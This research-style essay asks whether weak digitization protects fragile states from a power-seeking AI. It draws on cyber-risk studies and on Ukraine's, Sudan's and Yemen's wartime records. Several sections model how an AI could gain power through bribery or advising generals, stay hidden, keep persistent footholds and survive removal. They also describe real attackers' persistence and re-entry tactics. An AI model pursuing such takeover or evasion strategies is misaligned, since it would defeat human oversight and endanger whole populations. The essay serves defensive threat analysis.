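Moody's, a credit rating agency, compared 143 national governments and similar borrowers. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reports that those with higher credit ratings tended to have stronger cybersecurity despite being more exposed. Countries with less developed technology had fewer systems to hack but tended to be more vulnerable overall. Moody's also thought attackers were moving toward less prepared countries.

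This seems to count directly against the claim that low digitization protects fragile states. But Moody's measured cybersecurity with the same ITU index as the World Bank, so the two studies are not independent. Both show that poorer and weaker states score badly on that index, but not that the least digitized states suffer more harm. S&P Global Ratings' *Cyber Risk In A New Era* (2022) similarly concludes that governments with weaker institutions are probably less prepared and therefore more likely to be affected, though this is credit analysts' judgment rather than a separate count of attacks.

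In the peer-reviewed paper *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, Calderaro and Craig (2020) offer an explanation for the weak defenses. They note that internet use in the least developed countries rose from 4% in 2010 to 18% in 2017, faster than those countries could learn to secure it. They then tested what best explains a country's cybersecurity capacity, using two editions of the ITU index and a separate Estonian index. It was how much scientific and technical knowledge the country produced, while cyberattacks and foreign rivals had little observable effect.

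If that is right, a fragile state needs engineers and universities to build good defenses, however often it is attacked, and a long war tends to drive out or destroy both. An earlier study by Makridis and Smeets concluded the opposite, that threats matter more than a country's own resources. But Calderaro and Craig object that the study based its measure of threat on population, raw materials and military power, which are poor indicators of the dangers a country faces.

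Belkhamza, in *Bridging the Cyber Gap*, sorts countries by whether their digital adoption and their security capacity are high or low. Those low on both carry what he calls a "deferred vulnerability": they look safe while they have few systems, and the weakness appears once they digitize. He offers no new data, but he does propose a way to measure the problem. It puts digital adoption and security capacity on a common scale, relative to the world average, and subtracts one from the other:

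gap = digital adoption − security capacity

Subtracting one scale from the other has a drawback for fragile states, because a country far below average on both scales can get the same gap of zero as a country far above average on both. Somalia and Sweden could get the same score, although Sweden could respond to an intruder far more effectively. A second measure, which tracks how quickly the gap is growing, is more useful because it could warn a government that new payment systems are arriving faster than people who can guard them.

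### Why weak states' records are the least complete

More than 40% of cyber incidents probably never become public, by the World Bank's estimate. The share is likely higher in a collapsing state, where victims may not notice an attack, the law may not require them to report it, and local journalists may have fled.

The World Bank's two sources give a rough idea of how much language alone affects the counts. Developing countries account for about 24% of incidents in the Maryland database, which relies mostly on English, and about 30% in the one that covers 98 languages. But covering more languages doesn't add attacks that nobody noticed. If a rich country and a fragile state each suffered 100 attacks, and the rich country detected and disclosed 80% of them but the fragile state only 10%, the records would show 80 attacks on the rich country and 10 on the fragile state.

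A low count of incidents in a fragile state therefore fits both claims about AI takeover. There may have been few attacks because there was little to attack, or many that nobody noticed. To find out which, investigators would have to check a sample of computers in fragile states for signs of intrusion instead of waiting for reports.

### Commitments on paper

The ITU index measures commitments, such as a cybercrime law, a national strategy or an official response team, rather than how quickly that team removes an intruder. Low-income countries have gained the most points since 2020. Across developing countries, legal commitments are the most advanced, and passing a law takes much less time than training people to enforce it.

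Ecuador's score rose by more than 60 points between 2020 and 2024, but in 2023 an attack on its electoral system kept most voters abroad from using the system before the polls closed. Mexico is in the World Bank's well-protected group, but its government spends less than $1 per person on cybersecurity, compared with more than $30 in Canada and the United States. Moody's also found that poorer countries often have the same kinds of strategies and laws as richer ones. They probably differ in how well they carry them out.

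Moody's (2026) comes closer to measuring performance by examining how long organizations leave known flaws unfixed after attackers have begun to exploit them. The delay varied considerably by location, even among organizations with similar numbers of online systems. This suggests that a country's circumstances affect its security separately from how digitized it is. Industries that left such flaws open for more than 45 days tended to have more incidents later.

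Commitments to cybersecurity may still have some value. *Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav, 2026) covers 178 countries and finds that better preparedness was associated with faster growth in industries vulnerable to cyberattack. A one-standard-deviation rise in preparedness, roughly the difference between an average country and a well-prepared one, was associated with 1 to 2 percentage points more annual growth in these industries relative to less exposed ones. The effect was slightly larger in high-income countries, possibly because the same measures work better there. However, economic growth is only distantly related to a state's ability to remove an AI.

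### The attackers were human

The records end in early 2024, before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves, so they reflect the choices of human attackers. An AI might attack a poor ministry that people had left alone.

In rich countries, 80% of the recorded incidents were mainly about money, compared with 41% in developing countries. Most of the rest in developing countries were political, with public administration the most frequent target. This may matter because an AI seeking power over a country would probably also be more interested in the government than in quick profits. But the political incidents include protests, and taking a ministry's website offline for a day doesn't give a protester lasting access to its systems.

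### How much do other routes add?

An invented example shows where the two claims disagree. Suppose a country's risk follows this formula:

risk = (exposure + other routes) × (1 − protection)

"Other routes" are the ways to gain power that need no hacking, such as paying a militia or advising a general. Country A is a fragile state with few computers. Country B is partly digitized and moderately defended, while country C is highly digitized and very well defended. All the numbers are made up:

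| Country | Exposure | Protection | Risk if other routes add 0 | Risk if they add 10 | Risk if they add 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 0.95 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

If other routes add no risk, B is the worst off and A is the second worst, as in the World Bank's ranking. Low digitization makes A safer than B but not safer than C.

Each point from other routes adds 0.8 to A's risk and 0.5 to B's, because A stops a smaller share of the threats it faces. A's risk starts 7 points below B's, and each point from other routes narrows the gap by 0.3, so A's risk exceeds B's once other routes add more than about 23 points (7 ÷ 0.3). Two people who agree on every exposure and protection score could still disagree about whether A or B is in more danger, because one thinks other routes add 10 points and the other thinks they add 40.

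The threshold depends heavily on A's defenses. If A's protection were 0.4 instead of 0.2, other routes would have to add more than 90 points before A became worst off. If it were 0.1, 15 points would be enough.

The formula also assumes that the same protection works against every route, but a well-maintained server does not stop an AI from bribing a commander. If protection worked only against hacking, the other routes would add the same amount of risk to all three countries, and B would always be worst off. A can be worse off than B only if B's institutions are also better at noticing suspicious payments or keeping officers loyal. They probably are if B has working banks and courts, but a good cybersecurity score does not show that it does.

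The other routes can also differ in size between countries. A chatbot can reach more people in B, while A may have more armed groups willing to make a deal. If the other routes added 15 points in A and 30 in B, the scores would be 20 and 30, and B would still be worst off.

The results also depend on the choice to multiply exposure by lack of protection rather than average them. In a comparison of industries, Moody's (2024) gave exposure a weight of 60% and defenses 40%. A weighted average of exposure and lack of protection, using those weights and no other routes, would give A, B and C the same score, 38. This is because an average counts weak defenses as a danger even where there is nothing to attack, while multiplying treats them as harmless there.

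The World Bank's records count unauthorized acts carried out through computer systems or networks, so they cannot show how much other routes add. They would not include a general who follows an AI's advice or a militia that takes money from one.

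## How did Ukraine become harder to attack during the war?

Ukraine's history can show how one country's defenses change under repeated attack, which cross-country records can't. Russia has been at war with Ukraine since 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. But Ukraine's most damaging cyberattack probably came in 2017, when the fighting was still confined to the east. Since then, attackers have tried much more often and mostly achieved less. Ukraine is therefore the best counterexample to the weak-target assumption, the belief that war makes a country easier to attack.

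### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Ukraine in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had broken into the developer's servers and hidden the malware in the update. Inside an organization, it copied itself from one computer to the next within minutes. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not help because its makers had built no way to recover the files.

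The attack disrupted banks, ministries, hospitals and Kyiv's main airport. Staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. A presidential official estimated that the malware had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. Organizations needed days or weeks to get working again.

NotPetya also spread outside Ukraine. At the shipping company Maersk, it destroyed all but one copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network. That copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before the malware arrived. The unreliable power supply protected the data, much as the protection claim would predict. But the copy was useful only because Maersk had people who could fly it to Britain and use it to rebuild thousands of servers.

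In October 2017, Ukraine's parliament passed the country's first general cybersecurity law, which it had been debating since before the attack. The law divides responsibility for cybersecurity among the security service, the police, the central bank and other agencies, and requires companies that run critical infrastructure to protect their systems. The National Security and Defense Council still treats the law as the basis of the national cybersecurity system in its review of the country's cyber defenses, *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*.

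### The satellite network and the power grid, 2022

About an hour before the full-scale invasion began on February 24, 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by the US company Viasat and used by Ukraine's army and police. They entered the network's management system through a badly configured remote connection and sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. Viasat stabilized the network within days but had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. A German manufacturer also lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which went on producing electricity.

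The Ukrainian army still had landlines and other radio links, and the first Starlink terminals arrived within a week. The army came to rely heavily on Starlink, which Russia has found harder to shut down.

In April 2022, the group behind Ukraine's earlier blackouts tried to cause another. It had installed Industroyer2, a new version of the malware used in December 2016, and set it to open breakers at high-voltage substations on the evening of April 8. Other programs would then have wiped computers to slow the recovery. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found the malware in time with help from Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET. Officials said about two million people would have lost power if the attack had succeeded. CERT-UA wrote in an early document that the attackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but officials later called this a mistake.

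The group changed its method and succeeded six months later. In October 2022 it used the grid operator's own control software to open breakers, so it needed no special malware. This caused a blackout while Russian missiles were hitting the power system. The public learned of the attack only in November 2023, when the US security company Mandiant reported it. During a bombardment, few people would suspect hackers of causing one of many power cuts.

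### Kyivstar, December 2023

On December 12, 2023, attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, and 24 million subscribers lost service. Some cash machines and card terminals stopped working, as did air-raid sirens in some towns. In Lviv, workers had to turn off the street lights by hand because the lights were controlled over Kyivstar's network.

Some calls were possible again the next day, and Kyivstar had restored all its services by December 20. Two other national operators kept working during the outage and sold SIM cards to Kyivstar's customers, an alternative that most people in Sudan lacked during the blackout there two months later.

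Ukraine's security service, the SBU, later said the intruders had been inside the company since at least May. Although the company was large, had its own security staff and was an obvious target in a war, it had failed to remove them in about seven months.

### The state registers, December 2024

A year later, attackers broke into the Justice Ministry's registers, which record property, companies, births and marriages. The РНБО review describes this as an attempt to destroy the data. For a few weeks, people could not sell cars, file legal claims or register marriages digitally, according to *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview by Estonia's cyber agency, RIA. Registry offices went back to recording births and marriages on paper.

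A pro-Russian group claimed it had also deleted the backups, including copies in Poland. Since the ministry restored the registers, at least one good copy must have survived. Oleksandr Potii heads the SSSCIP, the Ukrainian service that runs CERT-UA. He told RIA that the lesson was to keep backups isolated from the systems in daily use. A copy in another country is safe from a missile, but an intruder can delete it if the same password opens both the copy and the main system.

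Ukraine improved more in preventing attacks from getting far enough to require a long recovery than in recovering faster. Recovery times did not fall steadily over these years. Kyivstar took eight days to recover, and the registers took longer than many of NotPetya's victims.

### Copying state data abroad

Ukrainian law long barred government agencies from keeping their data in commercial clouds. Parliament lifted the ban a week before the full-scale invasion, and ministries began copying their records to data centers that Amazon and Microsoft run in other European countries. Amazon brought in suitcase-sized storage devices for data that would have taken too long to send over the internet. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems to the cloud in less than 45 days.

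*Wartime Ukraine offers global lessons on the future of cyber resilience* (Bakalynskyi and McDonough, 2026) describes cloud backups and the storage of critical data abroad, which began as emergency measures, as now routine. Ukraine has also set up a National Backup Center, where operators of critical infrastructure keep copies of their data. Officials quoted in *Ukraine’s case*, an article by eGA, an Estonian nonprofit that trains Ukrainian specialists, say that the country has given up trying to protect everything and now aims to recover quickly.

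In September 2026, Russian strikes damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv, which tested these arrangements. Around 100,000 internet subscribers had outages, according to h.ua's *Уряд посилив кіберзахист органів виконавчої влади після атак на дата-центри* (2026). But the digital ministry said in Укрінформ's *У Мінцифри кажуть, що підготувалися до ударів по датацентрах* (2026) that the state's digital services kept running on spare capacity in Ukraine and abroad. The ministry has an interest in saying so, though it could hardly have hidden a general failure from millions of users.

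But protection is uneven. After the strikes, the government released 518.3 million hryvnias for backup systems at state agencies, which suggests that some agencies still lacked reliable ones. In 2025, attackers permanently destroyed one Ukrainian bank's data, including every backup. According to the РНБО review, which does not name the bank, the attack had no serious effect on the financial sector.

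### Monitoring and sharing information

The SSSCIP's State Cyber Protection Centre monitors government agencies and critical infrastructure for intruders. It installs sensors that record an organization's network traffic and connects protective software on individual computers. Both send data to one operations center, where analysts check it day and night, so agencies that can't afford their own night shift are still monitored overnight.

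At the end of 2025, Ukraine's system for detecting and responding to cyberattacks had 93 network sensors and covered more than 46,500 workstations and servers, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System 2025 Annual Report*. By mid-2026 it covered about 81,000 machines in 357 organizations, according to *Під постійним контролем Державного центру кіберзахисту наразі перебуває 81 тис. робочих станцій* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026). Ukraine's register of critical infrastructure lists more than 4,600 facilities, so many operators probably still depend on their own monitoring. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, runs a separate system.

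Central monitoring also lets defenders use an attack on one target to protect others. In February 2025, CERT-UA detected an attack in which Sandworm, the Russian military group responsible for NotPetya, emailed malicious attachments. Potii says analysts then found similar activity against more than 20 logistics companies and 25 developers of industrial control systems in Ukraine, as well as organizations elsewhere in Europe. This allowed CERT-UA to respond before the attack succeeded.

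Ukraine shares some threat information automatically. More than 500 internet providers use a national filter that blocks known phishing sites, which imitate banks or government pages to steal passwords and money. The filter had blocked about 72,000 such sites by the end of 2025. The central bank's response team also sent 340 warnings in 2025 through a platform that sixty banks belong to.

Allies contribute money, equipment and intelligence. The Tallinn Mechanism, a group of donor countries that supports Ukraine's civilian cyber defense, raised more than €61 million in 2025. Foreign security software companies also see attacks on customers in many countries, which helps them recognize malware that is new to Ukraine.

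### Practice and experience

In November 2025 the government approved a national response plan that sets out who does what during an attack. Ukrainian teams also take part in international exercises such as Locked Shields, where they defend simulated networks against live opponents. One project by eGA and the SSSCIP trained 386 specialists from more than 50 institutions, though such numbers don't measure skill. The state railway provides better evidence that preparation helps. It had backup procedures ready when an attack shut down its online ticket sales for days in March 2025, so it could still sell paper tickets at stations, and the trains kept running.

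Repeated attacks have also taught investigators to keep watching after they have removed an intruder. SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, a report on the second half of 2025, describes how investigators reset stolen passwords at a critical infrastructure facility and then monitored the affected accounts. Someone kept trying to log in from addresses inside Ukraine. The addresses belonged to hacked network devices that Sandworm was using to disguise where its attacks came from. By studying the traffic through these devices, investigators could find more hacked devices and the group's next potential victims.

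Bakalynskyi and McDonough say thousands of professionals from business, universities and volunteer networks have joined Ukraine's cyber defense since 2014. The war gave them more practice against skilled attackers than any exercise could.

Ukraine introduced most of these measures in the same few years, so it is impossible to tell which helped most.

### More services online

Ukraine kept moving services online throughout the war, so having fewer computers does not explain its progress. By the end of 2025, its public service platform Diia offered more than 150 services and had 22.7 million users, according to the National Security and Defense Council (РНБО) review. Ukrainians use Diia to show their identity documents, register businesses and claim compensation for destroyed homes. Some of its services stopped in December 2024 because the Justice Ministry registers they relied on were unavailable.

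This makes Ukraine an awkward case for the claim that low digitization protects fragile states. Its exposure grew, so any fall in serious damage must have come from stronger defenses, a change in the attackers' goals, or both.

### More incidents but fewer severe ones

CERT-UA handled 1,348 incidents in 2021. NSDC's *Ukrainian Experience is Changing Global Cybersecurity* (2026), a statement by the security council, puts the figure for 2025 at more than 5,900, up 37% in a year, and says that incidents with critical consequences have become rarer every year. The exact totals in dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* are 4,315 for 2024 and 5,927 for 2025. SSSCIP divides the 2025 incidents by severity:

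| Severity | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 0 |
| High | 6 | 5 |
| Medium | 2,944 | 2,895 |
| Low | 67 | 9 |
| All | 3,018 | 2,909 |

Incidents of critical or high severity fell from 59 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. If they had made up the same share of all incidents as in 2024, there would have been 81 in 2025.

The total number of incidents can rise while their severity falls because CERT-UA counts attempts as well as successes. It records malware distribution separately from infections, so an email that infects nobody still adds to the total. UNN's *Hackers change tactics* lists 2,058 cases of malware distribution for 2025 but only 988 infections. Phishing cases rose from 843 to 1,727, accounting for more than half of that year's increase in incidents.

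Better detection and reporting may also have raised the total. A law passed in March 2025 requires owners of the systems it covers to report all cyber incidents, although many of the detailed rules took effect only late that year. But wider monitoring does not always find more incidents. The State Cyber Protection Centre reported 730 incidents in 2025 and handled 248 in the first half of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026). That is a third below the 2025 pace, even though the centre was monitoring far more machines.

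Counting more minor incidents would lower the share of severe ones, but it could not reduce their number from 59 to 12. Officials offer two explanations for that drop. Potii says destructive attacks have not become less frequent, but defenders now stop many of them early. The РНБО review puts more weight on Russia's shift from destruction to long-term spying. It says large destructive attacks were rare in 2025 and aimed mainly at a psychological effect. Both accounts can be true if Russia still attempts many small destructive attacks but fewer large ones. In that case, better defense explains only part of the improvement.

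### How far to trust the official figures

The agencies that publish these figures are also responsible for the defenses, and they do not always use terms the same way. The SBU says it stopped 3,010 critical incidents and attacks in 2025, while CERT-UA recorded one critical incident. The SBU's figure apparently includes attacks it stopped before they did much harm. The State Cyber Protection Centre says it *reported* 730 incidents in 2025, but the РНБО review says the Centre's monitoring *prevented* 730.

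The count leaves out some incidents. SSSCIP warns that the apparent fall in attacks on the military does not reflect the real situation, because the armed forces' own cyber units handle many of them. CERT-UA also can't count intruders nobody has found. If it had counted Kyivstar's intruders only when the network failed, its figures for the previous seven months would have understated the threat.

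Evidence about damage is weaker still. Most Ukrainian organizations either do not assess their losses or do not publish them, so the security council asked 317 officials and military experts to rate the consequences of attacks in 2025 from 0 to 5. Regional authorities gave much lower ratings than the others, which the council took as a sign that these authorities underestimated the risk.

*War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, from Estonia's RIA, calls 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major societal impact. Estonia is a close ally that helps fund Ukraine's defenses, and this judgment treats the railway attack as less than major. But nobody could hide an outage like Kyivstar's from 24 million subscribers. The official record is therefore fairly reliable evidence that there was no nationwide disruption in 2025, but much less reliable evidence of how many systems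 intruders had entered.

### What changed in 2026

RIA also warned against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year, because serious attacks usually need long, hidden preparation. The small decline in incidents in late 2025 did not last, which supports that caution. CERT-UA handled 3,309 incidents in the first half of 2026, 9.6% more than a year earlier and 14% more than in the previous six months, according to Компьютерное Обозрення's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026).

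Infections made up 15% of these incidents, according to InternetUA's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026). That is about 500 infections, roughly the half-yearly average for 2025, so the number of successful attacks was no longer falling. The published figures are broken down only by type of attack, so they do not show whether severe incidents stayed rare. Microsoft's latest ranking places Ukraine third in the world and first in Europe for cyberattacks, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel* (2026).

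In October, the government ordered all executive agencies to form cybersecurity teams immediately, hire specialists and buy the necessary software. It cited the damage to Kyiv's data centers and the growing use of AI by Russian hackers. Ukrainian law had required state bodies to set up such teams since 2025, so the order suggests that many had not complied.

Shortly afterward, a cyberattack disrupted the app that warns Ukrainians of air raids. By early November the app was partly working again and users were receiving alerts on their phones, according to Regionews.UA's *Застосунок "Повітряна тривога" частково запрацював після кібератаки* (2026). Ukrainians still had street sirens and messaging channels to warn them of raids. But the attack disabled a service that people use to decide whether to take shelter, so Estonia's verdict on 2025 may not hold for 2026.

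## Does Ukraine's experience carry over to collapsing states?

Ukraine's experience shows that war by itself does not always make a country an easier digital target for as long as the war lasts, since serious incidents there became much rarer as the full-scale war went on. War may still attract more attacks, as it did in Ukraine, and it may make attacks succeed more often in most other countries. Ukraine's experience also doesn't show what happens when a country's institutions break down, because Ukraine's kept working.

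Serious cyber incidents in Ukraine rose sharply in the first year of the invasion, but the rise is poor evidence that war had weakened the country's defenses. SSSCIP's *War and Cyber* (2025) counts 403 incidents of critical or high severity in 2021, 1,048 in 2022 and 367 in 2023. The total number of incidents also rose in 2022, and the serious ones went from 30% to 48% of that total. But many of the early attacks exploited existing weaknesses, and intruders had been inside a significant number of the systems since 2020 or 2021. Russia had built up this access before the invasion and then used it.

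### Control of territory and networks

Ukraine's government kept its capital and most of its territory, so it could still change laws and give orders to network companies. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (Black, 2023) argues that the main lesson is Ukraine's ability to adjust, more than any particular measure it took. Another country could buy the same sensors and cloud storage, but it would still need a parliament that can change the law a week before an invasion, as Ukraine's did when it let ministries use commercial clouds. Black is unsure how well the Ukrainian model would work even in Taiwan, which has a stable government and advanced technology.

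Sudan's government had lost most of Khartoum, the capital, by the time of the February 2024 blackout. allAfrica reports that RSF fighters forced the phone companies' engineers at gunpoint to cut service and brought their own technicians to make sure the engineers obeyed.

Sudan then recovered faster than its reputation as a collapsed state would suggest. By February 12, the operator Sudani had set up a temporary data center in Port Sudan, where the army-led government had moved, and most cities regained some service, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes a wider move to Port Sudan using equipment from abroad. The recovery took a port, money, engineers and a government that wanted the network back, none of which Darfur had on the same scale. Dabanga found that during the outage, people in parts of Khartoum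 state charged a 30% commission to turn bank transfers into cash.

In Yemen, the Houthi movement seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and took over the country's main internet provider. The internationally recognized government launched a rival provider in Aden in 2018, but most of the country kept using the Houthi-controlled one. In January 2022, the Saudi-led coalition backing the government bombed a telecom building in the port of Hodeidah, and most of Yemen lost internet access for about four days. A government that doesn't control the main network cannot search it for intruders, however good its specialists are.

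### Public records

Ukraine restored its state registers within weeks of the December 2024 attack. Sudan also had a modern system to lose, a centralized electronic civil registry that was introduced in 2011 and tied each person's identity number to biometric data, according to Landinfo's *Report Sudan* (2023).

The war interrupted that system in ways that backups alone could not fix. North Darfur's passport and registry offices closed for more than six months, according to Radio Tamazuj's *North Darfur resumes passports and civil registry services*. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, mentions a strike that targeted the passport and civil registry. When crowds later overwhelmed passport offices in two cities, a police spokesperson blamed the delays partly on staff who did not know the computer systems. The spokesperson also said that passports for Darfur would be printed in Port Sudan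 and sent by convoy to the city of El Fasher, according to Radio Dabanga's *'Severe overcrowding and delays' across Sudan's passport offices*. The RSF captured the city in October 2025.

Paper records are not safe in a war either. Hackers cannot reach them, but they can be looted or damaged by damp and fire. About 30 million documents belonging to Sudan's national archive are at risk, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *30 Million Sudanese Historical Documents at Risk of Deterioration*.

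Sudan's government has kept digitizing. The Sudan Cybersecurity Authority (2026) announced a national digital identity, SUDAPASS, in the war's fourth year. This suggests that Sudan as a whole is not a collapsed state. It is better described as a country where the state works in some regions and is absent from others, and an AI could choose to operate in the regions where the state is absent.

### Years of practice and skilled staff

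Russia had been attacking Ukraine's networks for eight years before the full-scale invasion, but Ukraine suffered no large-scale destructive cyberattack between NotPetya in 2017 and 2022. SSSCIP says this pause let agencies build new facilities, improve regulations and prepare. A collapsing state may also face many attacks, but it is unlikely to have such a pause or the money to use it well.

After the invasion, Ukraine's government recruited leading specialists from private companies. Potii, the head of SSSCIP, told RIA that shared warnings stop attacks only when skilled local staff know how to respond to them. That limits how much foreigners can help a country with few such people.

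Ukraine did not need ideal conditions, though. SSSCIP reports too few qualified staff, too little licensed software, managers who don't care about security, and weak coordination between agencies. It also found very little demand for the monitoring services that the state and private companies offer. A poorer country could therefore get some of Ukraine's results without matching all of its resources.

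The evidence about technical staff in Sudan is limited. Enough engineers stayed for Sudani to build a data center within days, but the registry had to teach officers and soldiers to enter data and take fingerprints. Neither fact shows whether anyone there could find a skilled intruder.

### Foreign governments and companies

Ukraine had foreign help with cyber defense before the invasion. US Cyber Command specialists were searching its networks for malware in January 2022, and a European Union rapid response team began work two days before Russian troops crossed the border. The donor countries in the Tallinn Mechanism have since raised more than €241 million for civilian cyber defense.

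These figures come from *Offense is the best defense*, by Shynkarenko, Sarp and Montrey of the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The paper also describes help from private firms. By May 2025, 32 companies had given 25 Ukrainian organizations security tools worth €35.5 million through one volunteer network, and Microsoft and Amazon had provided free cloud services to more than 60 government agencies. The volunteer network struggled with unclear requests and too few staff. Private support seems to be declining, partly because donors are tired and Russia's attacks have seemed less harmful than people feared. Even Ukraine may therefore lose some of the conditions behind its success.

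Nearly all of Ukraine's foreign helpers backed one government and could send it specialists and equipment. In Sudan, Kempkey and colleagues count at least six outside states that give material support to the war's participants, but these states back rival armies, and each has reason to keep its ally's networks closed to the others. An offer to inspect an army's computers for a hidden AI could look like an attempt to spy on it.

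Technology companies also had something to gain in Ukraine, because studying Russian malware there helped them protect customers elsewhere. They might be just as interested in a misaligned AI in a collapsed state, but they would first have to suspect it was there.

### Russia's limits

In early 2022, many Western observers expected Russia to launch all-out cyberattacks, and US officials worried that malware would spread around the world as NotPetya had, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025). The damage was smaller than feared, and Ukraine's defenses are only one explanation.

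In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) gives three main reasons why the attacks weren't more useful to Russia: it had too little cyber capacity, its military used intelligence badly, and Ukraine and its partners defended exceptionally well. Russia could apparently keep up intense attacks for a few weeks at most, partly because its hackers stayed busy in other countries. Bateman doubts that the attacks would have been much more useful even if several of these causes had been reversed.

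Black shows how Russia wasted its head start. In January 2022, its hackers used data-wiping malware called WhisperGate against Ukrainian organizations, probably to frighten the public. By doing so, they lost access to valuable networks and alerted defenders worldwide more than a month before the invasion. They then used many of their more advanced tools in the first days of the war. When the plan to seize Kyiv failed, reported attacks paused for an extended period, and later ones were more hurried and opportunistic. Chatham House, a British research institute, likewise suggests that Russia had not planned for a long war and may have squandered its early advantages.

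Missiles also made hacking less important. Bateman estimates that physical weapons did at least a hundred times as much damage as cyberattacks to almost every kind of target. An army that can bomb data centers, as Russia did in Kyiv in September 2026, has less need to hack them.

The public evidence is too weak to say how much each cause contributed. Even the effect of the attack on Viasat's satellite network is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" but later agreed there was no information that the attack had worsened military communications.

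Each explanation for why Ukraine held up is discouraging for a collapsing state facing an AI. If Ukraine's strong defenses protected it, a country without them should expect worse. Russia's limits may have mattered instead, but an AI may not share them. With enough copies of itself, an AI could gain access to new systems while using the access it already had, and it would not have to pull hackers away from other countries. An AI without missiles would also have more reason to hack than Russia did.

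One limit Russia faced in Ukraine might still apply to an AI. An attacker who causes obvious damage usually loses access to the system and alerts other defenders, so an AI would have good reason to stay hidden.

### Why Russia's visible attacks are a poor guide to a hidden AI

Russia often wanted people to notice its attacks. Black explains that in Russian doctrine, hacking is valuable largely for its psychological effect, and that Russia meant its opening attacks of 2022 to make Ukraine look like a failed state that could not keep its services running. An AI seeking a foothold would instead want to stay hidden, at least until it was strong enough that discovery no longer mattered.

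But Russia also spied on Ukraine, and Bateman thinks collecting intelligence was probably the main aim of its wartime hacking. Ukraine therefore has plenty of experience with quiet intruders, and its known failures against them are serious. Black reports that months before the invasion, Russian military intelligence reactivated intrusions, some dating back to 2019. Intruders had access to Kyivstar's network for about seven months before they wiped its servers.

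The most recent evidence is CERT-UA's report on the second half of 2025, published by SSSCIP. In the first half of that year, many attackers used a tactic the report calls "Steal & Go," in which malware quickly took what it could without trying to stay on the computer. In the second half, attackers gradually shifted toward lasting access, which they could use to prepare further attacks. They often got back in through legitimate remote-access services.

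Some attackers also returned to old victims to check whether stolen passwords still worked or flaws remained open. CERT-UA says these attempts sometimes succeeded because the victim had not fully fixed the cause of the first break-in. Even in a country with years of practice, finding an intruder does not guarantee removing it. A collapsing state might restart its computers, see that they worked and assume the problem was fixed.

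The report describes several ways attackers stay hidden or get back in. The group Gamaredon creates more than a hundred malicious files on a single infected computer, and in 2025 it began hiding code in parts of the Windows file system attached to files that appear empty. Another group stole the contents of mailboxes and backup codes for two-factor authentication, which could help it return after a victim changed the password. Attackers also phoned people in fluent Ukrainian, sometimes with video, and won their trust before sending a malicious file. An AI could do all of this and hold many such conversations at once.

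Attackers had favored long stays before late 2025. In 2023, SSSCIP reported long-term spying and returns to old victims, and in 2024 it described both quick theft and efforts to stay hidden. Attackers seem to switch between quick theft and long stays as circumstances change, so one half-year does not establish a lasting trend.

CERT-UA caught enough quiet intruders to see the change, which a country without central monitoring probably could not have done. But it could only describe the intruders it caught, and counts of severe incidents don't reveal the others, because they mostly measure damage. Severe incidents stayed rare in the first half of 2026, with one critical incident and 20% fewer of high severity than in the previous half-year, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *У першому півріччі CERT-UA зафіксувала 3137 кіберінцидентів*. These figures would look the same if intruders were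 quietly preparing for later.

Ukraine has little experience with AI that acts by itself. Potii told RIA that in 2024 attackers mainly used AI to write phishing messages. In 2025 they also used malware that relied on AI to carry out malicious actions. One example is LAMEHUG, which belongs to a Russian military intelligence group. People were still in charge of these operations.

### One foothold is enough

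To disrupt a whole country, an attacker usually has to break into many systems or one very important one. To keep a foothold, it needs only one intrusion to survive. If defenders find and fully remove each intrusion with probability *r*, and there are *n* independent intrusions, then:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − *r*ⁿ

Suppose an AI gets into 50 systems in a well-defended country that removes 95% of intrusions. The chance that at least one intrusion survives is about 92%. In a fragile state with only five systems to enter, where defenders remove half of all intrusions, the chance is about 97%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong defense can prevent most damage and still fail to remove an AI completely.

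The formula probably makes the well-defended country look worse than it is, because intrusions there are not independent. Ukraine's investigators have used one hacked device to find others, and a discovery at one agency can lead to a search of all the rest. A collapsing state without central monitoring benefits much less from this.

The surviving intrusions would also matter more in the fragile state. An average of 2.5 survive in each country, but that is half of the systems the AI entered in the fragile state and only a twentieth in the well-defended one, where people have regained control of the other 95% and can keep looking for the AI. In the fragile state, one of the systems still compromised might belong to the phone company that handles everyone's money.

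## Would being offline help if an AI had already taken power elsewhere?

Removing every intruder from a country's computers would achieve little if an AI already controlled the foreign factories, banks and armies that the country depends on. Most of the struggle in a worldwide takeover would take place in the few countries with the most computing power. The claims that low digitization protects fragile states and that it leaves them defenseless both assume that the struggle takes place inside those states.

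Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so every account of how an AI would behave in one rests on argument. There is evidence only on narrower questions, such as what happens when outsiders cut off a country's fuel.

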